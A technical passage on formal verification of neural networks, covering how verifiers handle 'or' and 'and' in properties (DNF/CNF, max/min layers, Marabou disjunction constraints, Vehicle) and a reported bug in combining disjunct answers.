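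The scoring alone can move a tool several places. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The 2026 report lists 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and none for PyRAT. PyRAT finished third, just ahead of NeuralSAT, although NeuralSAT proved more properties (1,639 against 1,586). Speed earns no bonus, so a tool that takes 2 seconds scores the same as one that takes 90 if both finish within the limit.

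The verifiers also run on different hardware. Each team picks one of several equally priced cloud machines, for example one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or one with 32 cores and a GPU. In 2024, Marabou ran without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used one. Tools without a GPU took second to fifth place that year, and tools with one took the last three places. By 2026, however, all of the top eight used a GPU.

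The tools also differ in their attack programs, their supported layers and how carefully their developers tune them. α,β-CROWN uses cuts and, on smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver. Other entrants try to reduce splitting in different ways. ACT can use Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branch to explore next, and CORA repeatedly shrinks the region that could contain unsafe inputs. ACT finished tenth and CORA sixth in 2026, but we can't tell from a whole tool's rank how much either idea reduced splitting. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes only the splitting method, like the comparison of β-CROWN with and without clipping.

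## What should a verifier do with an “or” in the property it is asked to prove?

The property can add disjunctions to those from the ReLUs. The verifier works on the negated property, so every "and" in the property becomes an "or" in the counterexample query, and every "or" becomes an "and".

### Two ways to write the same problem

In the earlier robustness example with three classes, let class 1 be correct and call the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃. The property is "s₁ > s₂ and s₁ > s₃", and the counterexample query contains its negation, "s₂ ≥ s₁ or s₃ ≥ s₁". With ten classes, the property joins nine inequalities with "and", so the query contains a disjunction of nine inequalities.

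A rule of the form "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so a counterexample must satisfy A and violate B. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that must satisfy g(x) ≤ 0 whenever its state x has length at most 1. The property is "the length of x exceeds 1, or g(x) ≤ 0", and a counterexample is a state with length at most 1 and g(x) > 0.

Such rules are common in control engineering. A stability condition usually applies to a curved region, such as all states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some function V, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. The user therefore encloses the region in a box and asks for a proof that every state in the box either has V(x) > ρ or meets the condition. Asking for a proof that every state in the box meets the condition would be simpler, but that proof is likely to fail because the condition need not hold outside the region.

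VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification problems, uses the counterexample form, in which the file describes a violation of the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a query as a version number, one or more network declarations that introduce the input and output variables, and a list of assertions about those variables. Version 1.0 files contained only assertions. The Python interface that Li and colleagues present takes the property itself, rather than a violation of it, and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

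Someone who mixes up the two forms and copies "s₁ > s₂ and s₁ > s₃" into a VNN-LIB file ends up asking whether the network classifies at least one allowed input correctly. The verifier will usually return SAT, which looks like a violation even if the network is robust.

### When separate checks are enough

To prove "A and B" for all inputs, a verifier can prove A for all inputs and then B for all inputs. It can't always split "A or B" this way, because "A or B" can hold for all inputs even when A holds only for some of them and B only for the rest.

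A small example has one input x in [−1, 1] and the property

x + 0.1 > 0 or 0.1 − x > 0.

The first part fails for x ≤ −0.1 and the second for x ≥ 0.1, so at least one part holds at every point. A verifier that checks the parts separately can't prove this until it splits the interval.

| Interval | Minimum of x + 0.1 | Minimum of 0.1 − x | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −0.9 | −0.9 | no |
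| [−1, 0] | −0.9 | 0.1 | yes, by the second part |
| [0, 1] | 0.1 | −0.9 | yes, by the first part |

A single split is enough only if it falls between −0.1 and 0.1. Halving [−1, 1] splits it at 0, which happens to be in this range, but a verifier that always halves the interval would need four splits on [−1, 2].

The verifier doesn't need to split if it considers both parts together. The average of x + 0.1 and 0.1 − x is 0.1 for every x, so at least one of them is always positive. An LP solver also proves this from the counterexample query, which requires x + 0.1 ≤ 0 and 0.1 − x ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.2 ≤ 0, a contradiction.

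The advantage grows with a second input. If x₁ + x₂ replaces x, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the average of the parts is still 0.1, so the joint proof is the same. Separate checks must cover the inputs with boxes, and one part must hold throughout each box. If a box contains two points on the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 whose x₁ values differ by d, it also contains points where the sum is d and −d, so one part can hold on the whole box only if d is below 0.1. The diagonal runs from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1, so separate checks need at least 21 boxes.

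When all the parts are linear and the input region is a box, a suitable weighted average always exists if the property holds. This follows from LP duality. The outputs of a ReLU network are not linear, however, and then joint reasoning can fail too. Using the two ReLUs of the |x| network, take the property

0.1 − max(0, x) > 0 or 0.1 − max(0, −x) > 0

on [−1, 1]. It holds, because the first part equals 0.1 for x ≤ 0 and the second equals 0.1 for x ≥ 0. But at x = 1 the values are −0.9 and 0.1, so a positive average needs a weight below 0.1 on the first part, while at x = −1 it needs a weight above 0.9. No fixed weights satisfy both. An LP with the triangle relaxation fails as well, since at x = 0 it lets both ReLUs return 0.5. One split on either ReLU completes the proof.

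### One query for each alternative

The simplest way to handle a disjunction in the counterexample query is to run the verifier once for each part. The user first converts the query to disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of parts that are each a list of inequalities joined by "and". Robustness with ten classes gives nine queries with one output inequality each. Any verifier that accepts linear constraints can answer them, they can run in parallel, and the user can stop at the first SAT result. However, all nine queries concern the same network and input region, so separate runs may compute the same bounds on the hidden neurons nine times.

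The conversion can also multiply the number of queries. "(A or B) and (C or D)" becomes four queries: (A and C), (A and D), (B and C), and (B and D). A conjunction of m disjunctions with k parts each becomes kᵐ queries, so ten disjunctions with two parts each give 1,024.

The number of queries depends on how the user writes the property. One ACAS Xu property allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so one of these two manoeuvres must beat the four others. Negating this directly gives 16 queries, because each query pairs one of four manoeuvres that might match or beat "clear of conflict" with one of four that might match or beat "weak left". Apart from ties, though, the property fails only if one of the three remaining manoeuvres beats both permitted ones, which can be checked with three queries of two inequalities each.

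### Vectors and stacks in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN can deal with all the cases in a single run. Li and colleagues first write the property in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of clauses in which each clause is an "or". Their example mixes four conditions:

((F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0) and F₃ > 0) or F₄ > 0.

In CNF this becomes

(F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0 or F₄ > 0) and (F₃ > 0 or F₄ > 0).

For each clause, α,β-CROWN puts the functions into one vector and computes lower bounds on all the entries at once. It can close a region of inputs as soon as one entry has a positive lower bound, and that entry can differ from region to region. It puts each clause on the stack of subproblems as a separate item, and has proved the property once the stack is empty.

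The CNF of a property has one clause for each part of the DNF of its negation, so the cases still multiply with this approach. The direct negation of the ACAS Xu property would give 16 clauses instead of 16 queries, but a GPU can bound many clauses together.

α,β-CROWN computes the entries of a vector in parallel but compares each one with 0 separately. On the interval [−1, 1], both lower bounds are −0.9, so this check alone could not prove the property without splitting the interval at 0.

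The clipping formulas from Zhou and colleagues show how a verifier that uses bound propagation could avoid that split. A counterexample must violate the first part, so x ≤ −0.1 and the interval shrinks to [−1, −0.1]. There 0.1 − x is at least 0.2, so the second part holds. With two inputs, the same step only shrinks each input's range to [−1, 0.9], which is not enough. Complete clipping instead adds a multiple β of the violated part to the other part:

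0.1 − x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂ + 0.1).

Setting β = 1 cancels both inputs and gives a lower bound of 0.2 wherever the first part fails. This bound is the sum of the two parts, so the calculation reproduces the argument from the average.

### Moving the "or" into the network

A user can also append a layer that combines the parts into one output. "a > 0 or b > 0" means max(a, b) > 0, and "a > 0 and b > 0" means min(a, b) > 0. Li and colleagues list both functions among the operators that α,β-CROWN supports. For a verifier that supports only ReLUs, the user can write

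max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

A disjunction of k parts in the property then becomes k − 1 extra ReLUs, which the verifier can handle like any others.

For an "or" in the property, this works well with bound propagation. On the interval [−1, 1], the new output is

0.1 − x + max(0, 2x).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, 2αx, gives 0.1 + (2α − 1)x. The minimum is −0.9 when α = 0 or α = 1, but 0.1 when α = ½, which proves the property without a split. In general, the lower line turns max(a, b) into αa + (1 − α)b, so a verifier that tunes the slope is searching for the best weighted average of the two parts.

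An "and" in the property is usually better left alone. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the property is

x₁ + 1.5 > 0 and x₂ + 1.5 > 0.

Checked separately, each part is at least 0.5, so two bounds prove the property. With a min layer, the verifier must bound

x₁ + 1.5 − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

from below, which requires the upper line of the ReLU. That line is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so the bound is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = −1 this equals −0.5, and the proof fails. The min layer reduces two checks to one, but it adds an undecided ReLU to a problem that had none.

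The same kind of structure can be hard for verifiers when it sits inside a network. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generated problems for which they knew the correct answer in advance. One family uses pairs of ReLUs with inputs

w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂.

These add up to b₁ + b₂, so if that sum is positive, then for every x at least one input is positive. This is the interval example in more dimensions. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the score of the correct class is the smallest of these values. All other scores are 0, so the classifier is robust if every pair has a positive member.

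The property would be easy to prove if it were written as a logical formula. A counterexample needs a pair in which neither input is positive, which for any pair requires two linear inequalities that contradict each other. Checking this would take one small LP per pair, or 128 for the test problem with the most pairs. Troxell and colleagues instead gave the verifiers the whole network, with a limit of 600 seconds on a machine without a GPU. PyRAT proved all 14 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 13, but NeuralSAT proved only 6 and Marabou 2. The results show that some verifiers can fail to find a short proof when maxima and minima obscure it. Troxell and colleagues did not run the logical version, so the results don't show how much time it would save.

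### A disjunction as a constraint in the solver

Marabou can accept the "or" in a counterexample query directly. The user supplies a list of alternatives, each a list of linear constraints, and the solver treats the disjunction like any other constraint with several cases. Wu and colleagues list this constraint type as "DNF", and Marabou's preprocessor, search, mixed-integer encoding and proof generator all support it.

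An example in the Marabou documentation applies this to the inputs of a digit classifier. For every pixel, the code adds the disjunction

pixel = 0 or pixel = 1,

so the solver considers only images in pure black and white. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Converting these constraints to DNF would produce 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, separate queries, whereas the solver receives 784 disjunctions and can leave most of them unsplit if the bounds or an early contradiction make a split unnecessary. The code also restricts each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. This range is the convex hull of the two values, so the LP has a relaxation of the disjunction before any split.

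Without such a relaxation, an unsplit disjunction adds no constraints to the LP, as with the ReLUs in the DPLL(T) loop. In the robustness query, the disjunction is the only condition on the scores, so every combination of ReLU phases that some allowed input produces remains feasible, and splitting on ReLUs doesn't help at that stage. To make progress, the solver must compute bounds that rule out one of the parts, add a relaxation of the disjunction, or split on it.

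Vehicle, a language for stating requirements about programs that contain neural networks, uses Marabou but doesn't pass it the whole formula as one query. Vehicle's users can write about distances and speeds, while a verifier needs constraints on the normalised numbers that enter and leave the network. According to *Vehicle* (2024), the compiler turns a specification into a tree of queries, and Vehicle then runs Marabou on each query to find out whether it has a solution. Wu and colleagues write that Vehicle uses Marabou by default because Marabou's input language is richer and more flexible than those of more specialised verifiers. Vehicle can verify only what Marabou supports, but its users don't have to write the queries by hand.

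*Vehicle* (2022) gives the example of a network that steers a car. The specification becomes two queries, and Marabou proved both in about 20 seconds on a laptop. A requirement that keeps a quantity between two limits would normally give two queries, since its negation is "too low or too high". Vehicle then passes the result to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The final theorem is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the sensor error never exceeds 0.25 and the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time.

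### Combining the answers

A verifier that checks the parts of a query separately must combine the answers, using different rules for "or" and "and". In the table, "unknown" means the verifier reached no answer, for instance because it ran out of time.

| Answers for A and B | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, SAT | SAT | not determined |
| SAT, UNSAT | SAT | UNSAT |
| SAT, unknown | SAT | unknown |
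| UNSAT, UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| UNSAT, unknown | unknown | UNSAT |
| unknown, unknown | unknown | unknown |

For an "or", the verifier should return SAT as soon as it finds one part satisfiable, UNSAT only after it has refuted every part, and unknown in all other cases. For an "and", it has to solve the parts together, because separate SAT answers may come from different inputs. In the interval example, x ≤ −0.1 and x ≥ 0.1 are each satisfiable, but no x satisfies both.

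Troxell and colleagues found that a popular open-source verifier broke the rule for "or" in an optional presolve routine, which uses mixed-integer programming to try to settle the query before the main search. When the query contained several disjuncts, the routine appeared to return only the answer for the last one. Suppose that in the three-class example some allowed input lets class 2 overtake the correct class, but none lets class 3 do so. The answers are SAT and then UNSAT, so the correct result is SAT. The routine could return UNSAT and so certify a network that is not robust. With the classes in the opposite order, it would have returned the correct result because the last answer would have been SAT.

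The paper withholds the verifier's name because of anonymous peer review. Its developers accepted a fix that applies the rule above.

Troxell and colleagues discovered the fault using networks whose exact robustness radius they had computed. For each wrong class, they used a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the input that makes that class tie with the correct one. The smallest of these values is the radius, and any larger limit on the change gives a query that must be SAT. If the limit is also below the second-smallest value, exactly one disjunct is satisfiable, so a routine that returns only the last disjunct's answer will be wrong unless the satisfiable one comes last.

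Ordinary benchmarks are less likely to expose such an error. Many verifiers first run an attack program, and if it finds a counterexample, the faulty routine never runs. When no tool finds a counterexample, VNN-COMP treats the network as robust, so a false UNSAT goes unnoticed.
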